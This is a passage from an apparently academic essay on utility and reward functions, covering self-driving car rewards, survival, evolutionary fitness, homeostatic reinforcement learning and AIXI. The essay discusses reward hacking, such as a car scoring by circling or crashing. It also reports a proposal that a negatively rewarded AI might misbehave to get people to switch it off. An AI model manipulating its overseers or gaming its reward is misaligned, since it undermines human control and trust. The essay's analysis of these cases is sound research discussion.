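Of the 19 publications, 13 clearly rewarded cars for following heuristics, and another 2 arguably did. These heuristics included keeping to the centre of the lane, overtaking, staying out of other lanes and steering straight. They are reasonable most of the time, but a car penalised for changing lanes has a reason not to move away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. In one racing study, the researchers reported that their cars didn't take the best line, partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

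Any term in the function can discourage some good actions. A penalty for using fuel, for example, gives the car a reason not to accelerate out of danger. But fuel matters in itself, so if the weights are right, a car that gives up a little of something else to save fuel can be better overall. Hardly anyone cares about lane position for its own sake, so a car that improves its lane position at the expense of things people do care about is worse overall.

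Some forms of shaping are mathematically guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Suppose a car gains a point for each metre it moves towards its destination. If it also loses a point for each metre it moves away, driving in a circle earns nothing. Without that penalty, it can keep earning points by circling for ever and never arrive. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely, eight used shaping, and none of those eight discussed such a guarantee.

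Later work does not look much better. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers around 100 papers that used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Its table of rewards lists 38 papers that penalise distance from the lane centre or the planned path, but only 26 that reward reaching the destination or finishing the task. In several papers, the run ends if the car stands still for too long, often 30 to 60 seconds. This discourages the learner from parking indefinitely, but it also ends runs in which the car is rightly waiting for a blocked road to clear.

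The review includes older papers, so it can't show whether practice has improved from year to year. But Delavari and colleagues list poorly shaped rewards among the field's persistent problems, and they object that researchers typically combine several objectives into one number, which hides the trade-offs. They didn't repeat the eight checks, so their review doesn't show whether newer functions treat the risk of a crash more sensibly.

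### How bad is a crash?

One of the checks compares staying parked with driving well for half the route and then crashing. Presumably everyone prefers staying parked. Knox and colleagues could calculate both scores for nine reward functions, and seven of them gave the crash the higher score.

A utility function can rank a car that crashes above one that stays parked if the rewards for progress add up to more than the penalty for crashing. For example, if a car earns 1 point per metre and loses 100 for a crash, a car that crashes after 5 km scores 4,900 points, while a parked car scores none.

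The two functions that passed this check could still tolerate far too much risk. To measure that, add a third drive, in which the car arrives safely, and find the crash risk at which the function is indifferent between driving and staying parked. This is how the commuter's choices fixed the utility of the bus. Suppose arriving is worth +1, crashing −10 and staying at home 0. If the probability of a crash is q, the expected utility of driving is

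(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−10) = 1 − 11q

This is above 0 when q is below 1/11, so the agent drives unless the risk of a crash is at least 9%. At the break-even point, it completes ten trips for each crash. If each trip is 10 km and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 105 km.

Under even the strictest of the nine published functions, a car would be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Knox and colleagues roughly estimated the drunk teenager's crash rate by multiplying the rate for American drivers of that age by 37 to allow for alcohol. The estimate would have to be too low by a factor of 2,000 for the strictest function to require a car to drive even as safely as the drunk teenager. One of the nine papers presented its task as a racing game, so real-world standards don't apply to it.

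To see what a realistic penalty would look like, let a crash cost C points. Driving then breaks even when (1 − q) = qC, which gives

C = (1 − q) / q

American drivers have a crash that the police record roughly once every 800,000 km. At that rate, the risk on a 10 km trip is 1 in 80,000, and C is 79,999. The penalty of 10 was too small by a factor of about 8,000.

Even so, a penalty of 79,999 is probably too high. It makes a trip with an ordinary driver worth only as much as staying at home, whereas most people who drive to work presumably think the trip is worth the risk. Knox and colleagues suggest looking at what the law allows. American states let 16-year-olds drive but don't let anyone drive drunk, so society's break-even point may lie between the crash rates of sober and drunk teenagers. The higher rate is 37 times the lower one, so the right penalty is uncertain by about the same factor.

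Another proposal is to value every outcome in dollars. Governments already do this for small risks of death, and the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a trip is worth $20 to the passenger, one death counts as much as 580,000 trips. An average crash would cost far less, since most crashes kill nobody. This method spares the designer from inventing exchange rates, because they come from evidence about what people will pay. But poorer people will pay less to avoid the same danger, and a designer may not want a car to take more risks in poor neighbourhoods.

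A realistic penalty also makes it harder for a car to learn. With C at 79,999, a beginner that crashes on one trip in five loses about 16,000 points per trip. Its best policy is to stay parked, where it learns nothing about driving. Knox and colleagues argue that researchers should change the training rather than keep the penalty low. They could start with a car that already drives fairly well, or raise the penalty to its true value as the car improves. That seems right, because a crash does just as much harm when the driver is a beginner.

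### Ranking the rules

Designers can avoid choosing weights by ranking the rules by importance. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) presents a method for doing this, which the company nuTonomy used on its self-driving cars. In a rulebook, each rule measures how badly a possible outcome violates it, and some rules take priority over others.

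In the simplest case, the rules form a single list and the ordering is lexicographic, so a rule matters only when two manoeuvres tie on every rule above it. A rulebook can also leave two rules unranked against each other, which makes some manoeuvres incomparable, like the graduate's job offers in Leeds and Oslo.

If each rule is either kept or broken, a weighted sum can reproduce the list's priorities. With five rules, the penalties could be 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Breaking the top rule then adds 16 points, more than the 15 for breaking all the others. The two methods can disagree when outcomes are uncertain. A 1% chance of breaking the top rule adds only 0.16 points on average, so a car that uses these penalties will accept that risk to avoid certainly breaking the bottom rule. A car that puts minimizing the chance of a collision strictly first will break the bottom rule instead. Its preferences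 violate the continuity axiom, and they imply that it should never drive, since every trip carries some risk.

Strict ranking causes trouble even without uncertainty. Suppose a delivery van is blocking the lane and the car can only get past by crossing a solid line. The car will wait until the van moves if keeping to the lane ranks above making progress, and will cross the line to save even one second if the ranking is reversed. A sensible driver waits for a while, then goes round. The designer could add an exception for blocked lanes, but would then have to decide how long a lane must be blocked before the exception applies, which is the kind of trade-off the ranking was meant to avoid.

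Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, try to make the ranking less rigid. They rank safety first, then risk reduction, lane keeping, progress and comfort. They point out that a car with strict priorities might stay where it is, giving up a lot of progress for a negligible gain in clearance from other vehicles.

Their program makes a separate forecast for each objective. Each forecast covers the whole range of possible results, from very bad luck to very good, so the program can detect a small chance of disaster even when an action's average result is good. The program then constructs an ideal result from the best that any available action offers at each level of luck. An action's score is the negative of its average distance from this ideal. If two actions' scores differ by more than a set tolerance, the program prefers the higher-scoring one, regardless of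 lower-ranked objectives. Otherwise it treats them as tied and compares them on the next objective.

Suppose that braking, coasting and swerving score −0.1, −0.2 and −0.9 on safety, and the tolerance is 0.2. The car rules out swerving but treats braking and coasting as tied. If they also tie on risk and lane keeping, the car coasts, because coasting makes more progress.

The researchers tested the method in the CARLA simulator at junctions without traffic lights, with layouts the cars hadn't seen in training. They compared it with a standard learner that maximised a weighted sum of the same objectives, and with another that made separate forecasts but averaged them to choose an action. Traffic ranged from half the simulator's maximum to the maximum.

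| Method | Success, half traffic | Success, three-quarters traffic | Success, full traffic | Collisions, full traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 73.7% | 51.3% | 43.4% | 53.8% |
| Average of separate forecasts | 59.4% | 37.4% | 39.1% | 60.4% |
| Ranked, tolerance 0.4 | 76.3% | 58.0% | 45.5% | 51.2% |
| Ranked, tolerance 0.2 | 81.6% | 67.9% | 63.7% | 35.3% |

Ranking helped, although the best car still had a collision in more than a third of its runs in full traffic. Much of the improvement depended on the tolerance, which determines how much safety the car may give up for a lower-ranked objective. In full traffic, the ranked car did only 2 percentage points better than the weighted-sum car with a tolerance of 0.4, but 20 points better with 0.2. Choosing a tolerance is therefore a lot like choosing a weight. Abouelazm and colleagues tested only one set of weights, and a better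 set might have narrowed the gap.

Tolerances can also produce circular preferences. Suppose actions A, B and C score 0, −0.15 and −0.3 on safety, C makes the most progress and A the least, and all three tie on every objective ranked between safety and progress. With a tolerance of 0.2, B beats A on progress and C beats B on progress, but A beats C on safety. These preferences form a cycle, like the tenant's preferences over flats, so no utility function can represent them. The program still reaches a decision because it compares all three actions at once and eliminates C on safety before it considers progress.

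### Letting the passenger choose

The right weights may depend on who is in the car and why. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Drive My Way*, keep the weighted sum but let the passenger's instructions change it. Their reward is

R = w₁ × safety + w₂ × efficiency + w₃ × comfort

The safety term is 1 if the time to a possible collision is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. If a passenger is in a hurry, the system puts more weight on efficiency, aims for a higher speed and accepts a shorter time to collision. During training, OpenAI's GPT-5 set these numbers based on the instruction and a description of the scene. The researchers capped the values for each of three driving styles, and experts reviewed the results.

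In simulation, the car with adapted weights took an average of 26.9 seconds under aggressive instructions and 47.4 seconds under conservative ones, with success rates of 67.4% and 71.6%. With fixed weights, the success rate was about 71% for both styles, and the average travel time under aggressive instructions was 19.7 seconds. Adapting the weights made the car respond to its passenger, but at least under aggressive instructions it didn't improve the driving.

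A faster trip benefits the passenger, but pedestrians and other drivers share the added danger without being asked. The passenger's instruction shows what they want, but not how much weight that should have against everyone else's safety. In this system, the people who chose and reviewed the limits for each driving style decided that weight.

### Asking people to rate the driving

A developer can also collect human judgements of particular manoeuvres. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that the self-driving car company Waymo released for this purpose. The dataset contains 4,021 short recordings of situations that make up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving, such as a flock of birds on the road or a scooter falling over in front of the car.

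Researchers often evaluate a driving program by measuring the average distance between its planned path and the path the recorded vehicle took. This works badly when there is more than one good response. If the recorded driver went left round an obstacle, a program that goes right will get a poor score even if both paths are safe. Another common score heavily penalises leaving the road, even though that may be the right thing to do in an emergency.

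For the Waymo dataset, raters choose three paths from a set of possible paths for the next five seconds. At least one of the three must be good. Each path starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. They may deduct more if a path has several faults.

Taken literally, these deductions penalise danger far too little. A path with one safety fault scores 8, the same as a path that is inefficient and brakes unnecessarily. Unnecessary braking alone scores 9, halfway between a perfect 10 and an unsafe 8. By the indifference test, a car that maximised its expected rating would therefore be indifferent between braking unnecessarily and taking a gamble with equal chances of a perfect path and an unsafe one. In practice, a crash would usually involve several faults, and the raters could deduct more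 for it. They were also comparing paths rather than gambles, so their task didn't require the gaps between scores to reflect acceptable risks.

A new program will rarely choose exactly the same path as one of the three, so its score depends on how close it comes. At 3 seconds, a fast-moving car gets the full rating if it is within 1 metre of the rated path sideways and 4 metres lengthways. At 5 seconds the limits are 1.8 and 7.2 metres, and all the limits are tighter at low speeds. Outside them, the score is

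rating × 0.1^(d − 1)

where d is the distance divided by the limit, in whichever direction gives the larger number. For example, if the path has a rating of 10 and the car is 1.5 metres to one side of it after 3 seconds, the score at that moment is 10 × 0.1^0.5, or about 3.2. If the car is back within the limits at 5 seconds, it scores 10 there, and the average is 6.6. The program gets credit for whichever rated path gives it the highest score, and the final result can't be lower than 4.

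Because of this minimum, a safe path that the raters didn't consider gets the same score, 4, as a disastrous one. A program that exactly follows a path the raters gave 0 also gets 4.

The ratings measure something that distance doesn't. Xu and colleagues found only a mild correlation between the two across 19 entries to Waymo's competition. WayNet was among the closest to the recorded paths, but its rating was much lower than most of the others. HMVLM had one of the best ratings despite being farther from the recorded paths than many entries.

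Some competitors have used the ratings as a reward. Poutine, which learned partly by maximising the rating score, finished with 7.99, the highest score of the entries described in detail. AutoVLA used distance from the recorded path as its reward and finished with 7.56. Xu and colleagues attribute Poutine's larger gain from reinforcement learning mainly to its choice of reward, although the two programs also had different training data. But a reward based on the rating score penalises a dangerous path no more than an unfamiliar one if both would get the minimum of 4.

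### Cars on public roads

Waymo's rating scheme is for a research competition, and the company may set the trade-offs in its own cars differently. Regulators can check how cars behave without seeing the function behind that behavior. At the time of the survey by Knox and colleagues, California's Department of Motor Vehicles required companies testing self-driving cars to report each collision and how many miles their cars drove per disengagement. A disengagement is when the self-driving system switches off or a safety driver takes over.

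Neither measure is a good summary of driving. A safety driver who takes over at the first sign of trouble worsens the disengagement figure and may improve the collision figure. Miles per disengagement also depends on how difficult the roads are, and doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had taken over. Each measure covers distance and one kind of bad event, out of the eight things Knox and his co-authors consider important, so a car that stopped in front of a fire engine without hitting it could do well on both.

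Sometimes a regulator has to correct a trade-off after cars are already using it. The test version of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software allowed cars to roll through all-way stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Many human drivers do the same, and it saves a little time at what may be a very small risk, but it is illegal. In early 2022, after discussions with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars and disabled the feature with a software update.

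A utility function that included time, risk and obedience to the law could have favoured either rolling through a stop sign or stopping fully, depending on how heavily it penalised breaking the law when nobody was nearby. Copying human drivers wouldn't have produced full stops, because many of them roll through stop signs too. The recall settled the question by requiring a full stop even at an empty junction.

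## Is survival a utility function?

Survival seems easier to score than driving because people rarely disagree about whether an animal is alive. Hutter named surviving and spreading as the goal of animals and humans. The simplest utility function for survival assigns 1 to every history in which the agent is alive at a chosen time T and 0 to every other history. The expected utility of a policy is then the probability that the agent is alive at T, so this goal satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

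The best policy depends on T. Suppose a patient can have an operation that kills 5% of patients immediately and leaves 70% alive after ten years, or take tablets that leave 99% alive after one year and 40% after ten. The tablets are better if T is one year, and the operation is better if T is ten. The idea of survival doesn't determine which T to use. Also, a patient who cared only about being alive at T would have no reason to avoid dying the day after.

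The function also ranks outcomes only by the chance of being alive. It ranks ten years in a padded cell above ten years of ordinary life if the cell is slightly safer. Bruiger (2021) claims in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* that, biologically, "intelligence is the ability to survive", and accepts that every living thing is therefore intelligent. By that measure, a lichen that lives for a thousand years is more intelligent than any person.

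T is hard to remove. If every policy carries at least a small fixed risk of death each year, they all have probability 0 of surviving for ever, so they tie. The utility could instead be the number of years the agent lives, but a goal without a deadline or a discount can leave the agent with no best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an agent that can collect one reward whenever it likes, worth 1 − 1/t at step t. Waiting one more step always increases the reward slightly, but an agent that always waits gets nothing. A discount usually solves this problem, but choosing one is like choosing T with a gradual cutoff. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, a year of life fifty years from now counts for about half a per cent as much as a year today.

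### How to score death

Most learning systems have no term for survival. They collect rewards while they run, and death matters because it stops the rewards. Wyeth and Hutter give a small example. At each step, an agent chooses between a safe action that pays 1 and a risky action that pays 2 but has a 50% chance of ending everything before the payment arrives. The reward at step t counts for 2⁻ᵗ, so the first reward counts for a half, the second for a quarter, and so on. An agent that always chooses the same action can expect

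safe: 1 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 1

risky: 2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/8 + …) = 2/3

The agent therefore chooses the safe policy. If we subtract 3 from every reward, the safe action gives a reward of −2 and the risky one −1. The safe policy is then worth −2 and the risky one −1/3, so the agent chooses the policy that risks death.

Subtracting 3 from every possible result of a chess game would not change which move is best, because each game has exactly one result. Here, the agent loses 3 points per step only while it is alive. If each step after death also scored −3, the safe policy would still be worth −2, the risky one would be worth 2/3 − 3 = −7/3, and the agent would play safe again. Scoring death as zero therefore affects which policy is better. The risky policy can become better even when the living agent's rewards stay positive. Subtracting 0.6 leaves rewards of 0.4 and 1.4,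 which makes the risky policy worth 0.47 and the safe one 0.4.

Designers can make this choice by accident. Suppose a simulated car loses 1 point for each second on the road and 100 points for a crash, which ends the run. The car loses 600 points on a careful ten-minute trip, but little more than 100 if it drives straight into the nearest wall.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines death as the point after which an agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions. It proves the general result that a reward maximiser treats death exactly like entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. If the agent knows its environment and its rewards are never negative, it avoids certain death whenever some other action has positive expected value. If all its rewards are negative, it seeks certain death whenever it can. Death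 is the worst possible outcome when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best when they lie between −1 and 0.

Martin and colleagues tentatively propose using this as a safety device. An AI system with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was able to, instead of making itself more capable. They acknowledge that a suicidal system would also be dangerous, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself is a serious design problem. For example, the system might behave badly enough to make people switch it off.

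A utility function over whole histories requires even more decisions about death. Wyeth and Hutter point out that the designer has to give a value to every history that stops early. If the agent's goal is to write a novel, the designer must decide how much half a novel is worth, and whether it is worth more than a bad finished one.

They also question whether the mathematics is about death at all. In Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which relies on the universal prior, the probabilities of the next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter treat the missing probability as the chance of dying. It could equally represent ignorance about what comes next, and a cautious agent would then assume the worst continuation it considers possible. In the example with the safe and risky actions, no reward is lower than 1, so the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every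 step. The risky policy is then worth 4/3 and beats the safe one, so the agent's choice between them depends on how the designer interprets the missing probability.

### Why survivors underestimate danger

An agent that maximises its chance of survival needs to know what is likely to kill it, but its own experience is biased evidence. Suppose it initially believes that its surroundings are equally likely to be safe or to carry a 10% risk of death each day. It would be certain to survive 20 days in a safe world, but would have only a 12% chance of doing so in a dangerous one. If it is still alive after 20 days, it will therefore be 89% confident that it is safe and will estimate the next day's risk at about 1%, even though the risk is still 10% if the world is dangerous.

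Martin and colleagues prove that Hutter's ideal agent has this problem in an extreme form. As long as it survives, its estimate of the risk on the path it is following tends to zero, whatever the true risk. Only its own death could correct the estimate, and it can't learn from that. The result doesn't cover dangers the agent never tests. An agent that never jumps off a cliff has no evidence about the jump, and may go on believing that it would be fatal.

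Animals have better evidence than this, because they can see others die and they inherit fears from a population in which animals without those fears left fewer offspring. Natural selection therefore gives them information about fatal mistakes that no survivor could have collected itself. The obvious next candidate for a utility function is whatever natural selection increases.

### Counting offspring

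Biologists call an organism's success at leaving descendants its fitness, but simple arithmetic shows why the number of offspring doesn't work as the utility function.

Suppose that each plant of a steady type leaves 1.5 descendants every year. Each plant of a variable type leaves 3 in a wet year and 0.5 in a dry year, and wet and dry years are equally common. The variable type has the higher average, 1.75, but the steady type grows faster over time because population growth multiplies from year to year. Over one wet year and one dry year, the variable population multiplies by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and the steady population by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. After ten wet years and ten dry years, a single variable plant has about 58 descendants and a single steady plant has about 3,300.

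Long-run growth depends on the geometric mean, which for two equally common kinds of year is the square root of the product of their growth rates. This mean is 1.5 for the steady plant and √1.5, or about 1.22, for the gambler. A year with no offspring makes the product zero, however good the other years are.

If the weather is the same for every plant, the logarithm of the number of offspring is a utility function that ranks the plants correctly, because logarithms turn products into sums. It ranks them incorrectly if each seed lands on wet or dry ground independently. In a large population, good and bad luck then cancel out within each year, and the gamblers' numbers grow by a factor of 1.75 every year. After 20 years, each gambler has about 73,000 descendants, over twenty times as many as each steady plant.

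A plant that gambles has an equal chance of leaving 3 descendants or 0.5, whether or not the plants share their weather. The gamble is worse than a certain 1.5 descendants when they share it and better when they don't. No utility function that depends only on an individual's offspring can rank the two options correctly in both cases.

When the plants all get the same weather, a family can do better still by growing a quarter of its seeds as gamblers and the rest as steady plants. The family then multiplies by 1.875 in wet years and 1.25 in dry ones, and has about 5,000 descendants after 20 years. For a single seed, this is a lottery between two ways of growing, and its expected utility can't be higher than that of the better of the two. The mixture makes sense only for the family as a whole, so it isn't even obvious whose utility function it is.

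### Rewards that serve survival

Hardly any organism tries to maximise its number of descendants. As Vamplew and colleagues observed, animals have hunger, thirst and pain instead. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) tested whether such substitutes can increase fitness more than rewarding fitness directly. They defined the best reward function for a learner as the one that gives it the highest expected fitness across the environments it might be born into.

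Their simulated animal lives for 75,000 steps on a 6 × 6 grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness goes up by 1 for each step it is not hungry, and eating prevents hunger for one step. Water adds nothing to fitness, but the animal can't eat while it is thirsty. After a drink, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The animal learns from experience how to act. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned values to the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

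Many of these reward functions led to higher fitness than any reward based on fitness alone. Every function that did so penalised thirst, and the best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty but only −0.01 for being hungry and not thirsty. The size of the penalty mattered a lot, because animals with too strong an aversion to thirst stayed well watered but ate too little.

This is good evidence that a useful reward needn't resemble the goal it serves, although penalising thirst probably helps only because the animal has limited time to learn. With unlimited experience, it could learn that drinking makes eating possible. The best function also gave 1.0 for being fed and thirsty but only 0.5 for being fed and not thirsty. Someone inferring the animal's interests from these rewards would conclude that it should be thirsty after eating. Singh and colleagues say that fed animals were too rare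 for those two values to matter much.

The experimenters still had to choose the fitness function. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) uses no explicit fitness function. Its simulated agents inherit their parents' reward functions with random mutations, learn during their lives, reproduce, and die of hunger or old age. Some reward functions become common because the agents that have them leave descendants, so nobody has to rank the agents, select the best, or specify their purpose.

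### Keeping the body in balance

Hunger and thirst have something in common that could supply the missing formula. Both are signs that some quantity in the body has moved away from its proper level. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, build a reward function from this idea. Let hᵢ be the current level of a quantity such as blood sugar or temperature, and hᵢ* its ideal level, or set point. The animal's drive is its distance from all the set points together:

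D(H) = ( Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m)

The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(H before) − D(H after)

The numbers m and n determine how quickly drive grows with distance from the set point, and the theory fits animal behaviour best when n > m > 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, a meal that supplies one unit of energy reduces the drive of an animal 4 units short from 16 to 9, a reward of 7. For an animal 2 units short, the reward is 4 − 1 = 3. For one already at its set point, the meal overshoots and the reward is −1. If the animal that is 2 units short of energy is also 3 units short of water, the reward is only √97 − √82, or about 0.8. A single-number reward for food can therefore be larger when an animal is hungry and smaller when it is also thirsty, provided the reward depends on the state of the body.

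Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal which maximises its discounted reward also minimises its discounted distance from the set points. In discrete steps, rearranging the sum shows why:

total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

Here D₀ is the drive at the start and γ is the discount. Over a fixed period with no discount, the intermediate terms cancel and only the first and last states count. An animal that starved almost to death and then feasted would score the same as one that ate regular meals. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount the future.

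An older experiment supports the idea that animals learn to protect their set points. Researchers repeatedly gave animals a distinctive signal and then injected them with alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The temperature drop was large on the first day and gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the animals received only the signal, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. A simulated learner rewarded by Keramati and Gutkin's formula develops the same response. Later papers apply the theory to salt appetite (*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*) and to long-term feeding (*Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*).

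As a utility function for survival, however, the formula is incomplete because it doesn't specify how to count death. If the sum of rewards stops at death, the total is the same as if the animal had stayed at its last level of drive forever. Stopping the sum of distances instead gives the same total as if the animal had spent the rest of time at its set points. The two goals are equivalent for a living animal, but starving to death counts as permanent hunger under the first and as the end of hunger under the second. A well-fed animal killed by a hawk does well on both, unless the injury itself counts as a distance from a set point.

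The formula also takes the set points as given, without explaining why the goal is 37°C rather than 30°C. The usual answer is evolution, but that raises again the question of what, if anything, evolution maximises. The role of reward in animals is also unsettled. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) treats it as an open question whether a reward function corresponds to anything in us.

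### A limit on the risk of death

In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) conclude that biological goals aren't utility functions of any kind. They argue that animals' everyday goals violate the independence axiom, and that the ultimate goal of persisting and reproducing violates completeness.

Their case about everyday goals rests on the form of the goal, not the number of drives. They accept that a formula like Keramati and Gutkin's can combine several drives into one number, with weights that can change with the animal's state. But too much heat or too little water kills, so they think an animal treats each drive as a requirement to meet rather than a quantity to maximise. Their example is an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a "survival budget".

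Suppose an animal wants as much food as possible with at most a 1% risk of death. It can stay near its burrow (S) or cross open ground (R).

| Choice | Food | Risk of death | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S: stay near the burrow | 1 | 0% | Yes |
| R: cross open ground | 10 | 2% | No |
| Toss a fair coin between R and S | 5.5 | 1% | Yes |

S beats R because R is over the limit. By the independence axiom, this preference should not reverse when each option is mixed equally with S. Mixing S with itself gives S, and mixing R with S gives the coin toss, so S should be at least as good as the coin toss. But the coin toss beats S, because it is within the limit and yields more food. The goal therefore breaks independence, and no utility function over food and death can represent it.

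The goal also violates continuity. Suppose the animal could also feed at the edge of the open ground, for 6 units of food at a risk of exactly 1%. The edge is better than S, which is better than R. Mixing in any chance of R, however small, raises the risk above 1% and makes the result worse than S, so no mixture of the edge and R is exactly as good as S. Bowling and colleagues use similar examples to show that goals with limits on an average can violate both axioms.

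Subtracting a penalty for death from the animal's food can't make the fair coin the single best choice. Suppose the animal maximises food minus λ times the probability of death. S is then worth 1 and R is worth 10 − 0.02λ, so they are equally good when λ is 450. The animal always crosses the open ground when λ is below 450 and never does when λ is above it. At exactly 450, it is indifferent between R, S and every mixture of the two, so it has no reason to choose the fair coin over a biased one. Bowling and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Csaba Szepesvári that, in general, this kind of constrained goal can't be reduced to a single reward.

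A penalty on risk does work if the animal has a suitable option between the extremes. At 6 units of food and a 1% risk, the edge is the best choice for any penalty between 400 and 500. But the designer has to know the options to find that range. If the open ground yielded 20 units instead of 10, and the edge 11, a penalty of 450 would lead the animal to choose the open ground. A fixed penalty lets the risk rise when there is more food to gain, while a fixed limit keeps it constant.

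A lethal limit on temperature is a limit on the state of the body, and a utility function can easily represent it by giving 0 to every history in which the body gets too hot. Independence fails only if the limit applies to a probability or an average. Hamidi and Deacon acknowledge that their example depends on a limit of this second kind, but the fact that overheating kills animals doesn't show that they keep their expected risk below a fixed level.

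Such a budget would also be a strange way to survive, because an animal that ran a 1% risk of death every day would have less than a 3% chance of lasting a year. The animal would also have trouble following its own rule, because once the coin came up for R, it would face a 2% risk and have to refuse. An animal needs food mainly to avoid starving, so if staying near the burrow carries a 5% risk of starvation and crossing the open ground carries a total risk of 2%, crossing is safer. Combining the two dangers into a single probability of survival satisfies independence and removes the need for a budget.

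Hamidi and Deacon also cite evidence that the brain keeps its objectives separate. Individual dopamine neurons respond to errors in predicting different features of a reward, and simulated agents made of several competing "selves" have outperformed agents with one reward in complex, changing environments. This is a good reason to build a learner with several signals, but one function might still summarise the learner's choices, just as a company with separate departments can still maximise profit.

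### Does evolution have preferences?

One argument against completeness is based on the variety of living things. Grass and grasshoppers persist in different ways and under different conditions, and neither replaces the other. Hamidi and Deacon argue that there is no fact about which is better, so no complete ordering can rank the solutions that evolution produces. They describe persistence as a minimum standard that organisms meet, and quote Simon's view that organisms adapt well enough to "satisfice" but do not in general optimise.

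A minimum standard by itself gives a complete preference ordering. If all that matters is whether a lineage persists, every history in which it does is equally good and every other history is equally bad. This is again the utility function that assigns 1 to alive and 0 to dead, and it satisfies the completeness axiom because the axiom allows indifference. To show incompleteness, Hamidi and Deacon need grass and grasshoppers to be incomparable, not merely tied.

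We can use a test like the one for the graduate's job offers, where a £1,000 bonus separated indifference from incomparability. If two grasses compete for the same meadow, a slightly higher growth rate can decide which one takes over, so in a sense one is fitter. But a slightly faster-growing grass is still no better or worse than a grasshopper. The grass and the grasshopper therefore seem incomparable, at least if fitness means success in competition.

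But completeness is a condition on an agent's preferences, and it is hard to say whose preferences these would be. The graduate had to choose between Leeds and Oslo, but no grass chooses between being grass and being a grasshopper. Without a chooser, the missing ranking doesn't violate completeness. Hamidi and Deacon say later in the paper that evolution has no purposes and can't be an agent, which makes it difficult to treat its products as evidence about a goal.

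They could answer that the goal belongs to each organism, as their own account of agency suggests. They trace rewards back to set points, set points to evolution, and evolution to the physics of systems that maintain themselves. A candle flame uses up the conditions for its own existence, whereas their simplest model of an agent combines two chemical processes, one that produces catalysts and one that encloses them in a container. Each process would exhaust itself alone, but together they rebuild the structure that both depend on. Such a system can succeed or fail at persisting without a designer to set the standard.

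This may explain how a goal could belong to the system itself rather than to an engineer, although Hamidi and Deacon admit they haven't shown how such a process would work in a brain. Even if it does work in a brain, the only standard it provides is persistence, which doesn't determine how much risk a meal is worth, or whether a short life with many offspring is better than a long life with few.

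## Can an agent maximise utility in an environment it does not know?

Even a designer who knew exactly how much risk a meal is worth would still face the other half of Hutter's problem, the unknown environment. An agent needs probabilities for the results of its actions to maximise expected utility, and nobody can supply them in an unfamiliar environment. Hutter proposes an ideal agent, now called AIXI, that starts with the universal prior over all computable environments and learns from experience which of them it is in.

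### From a known environment to AIXI

In this theory, an environment μ is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward after any history and action. Write V(π, μ) for the total reward, discounted if necessary, that a policy π can expect in μ. An agent that knows μ should follow the policy

π* = argmax_π V(π, μ)

where argmax_π means "the policy π that makes the next quantity largest". In principle the agent can find this policy by working backwards from the last step. Hutter says there is nothing new in this. In chess against a perfect opponent, it amounts to minimax, the usual rule of choosing the move whose worst outcome is best.

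If the agent doesn't know μ, Hutter replaces μ with a weighted mixture of candidate environments. Each environment's weight depends on its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on a fixed computer called the reference machine. Each extra bit halves the weight. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defend this preference for simplicity with a number sequence. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

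Putting the mixture in place of the known environment gives AIXI:

π_AIXI = argmax_π Σ_{ν∈M} 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | A policy, with an action for every possible history |
| ν | One candidate environment |
| M | The set of all candidates that a program can simulate |
| Σ_{ν∈M} | Add up over every candidate in M |
| K(ν) | The length in bits of the shortest program for ν |
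| 2^(−K(ν)) | The weight of ν before the agent has observed anything |
| V(π, ν) | The expected total reward of π if ν is the true environment |

The formula selects a complete policy before the first observation, but that policy already includes learning from later observations. After a given history, each candidate environment counts in proportion to its original weight times the probability it gave to that history, as Bayes' rule requires.

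### An example with two buttons

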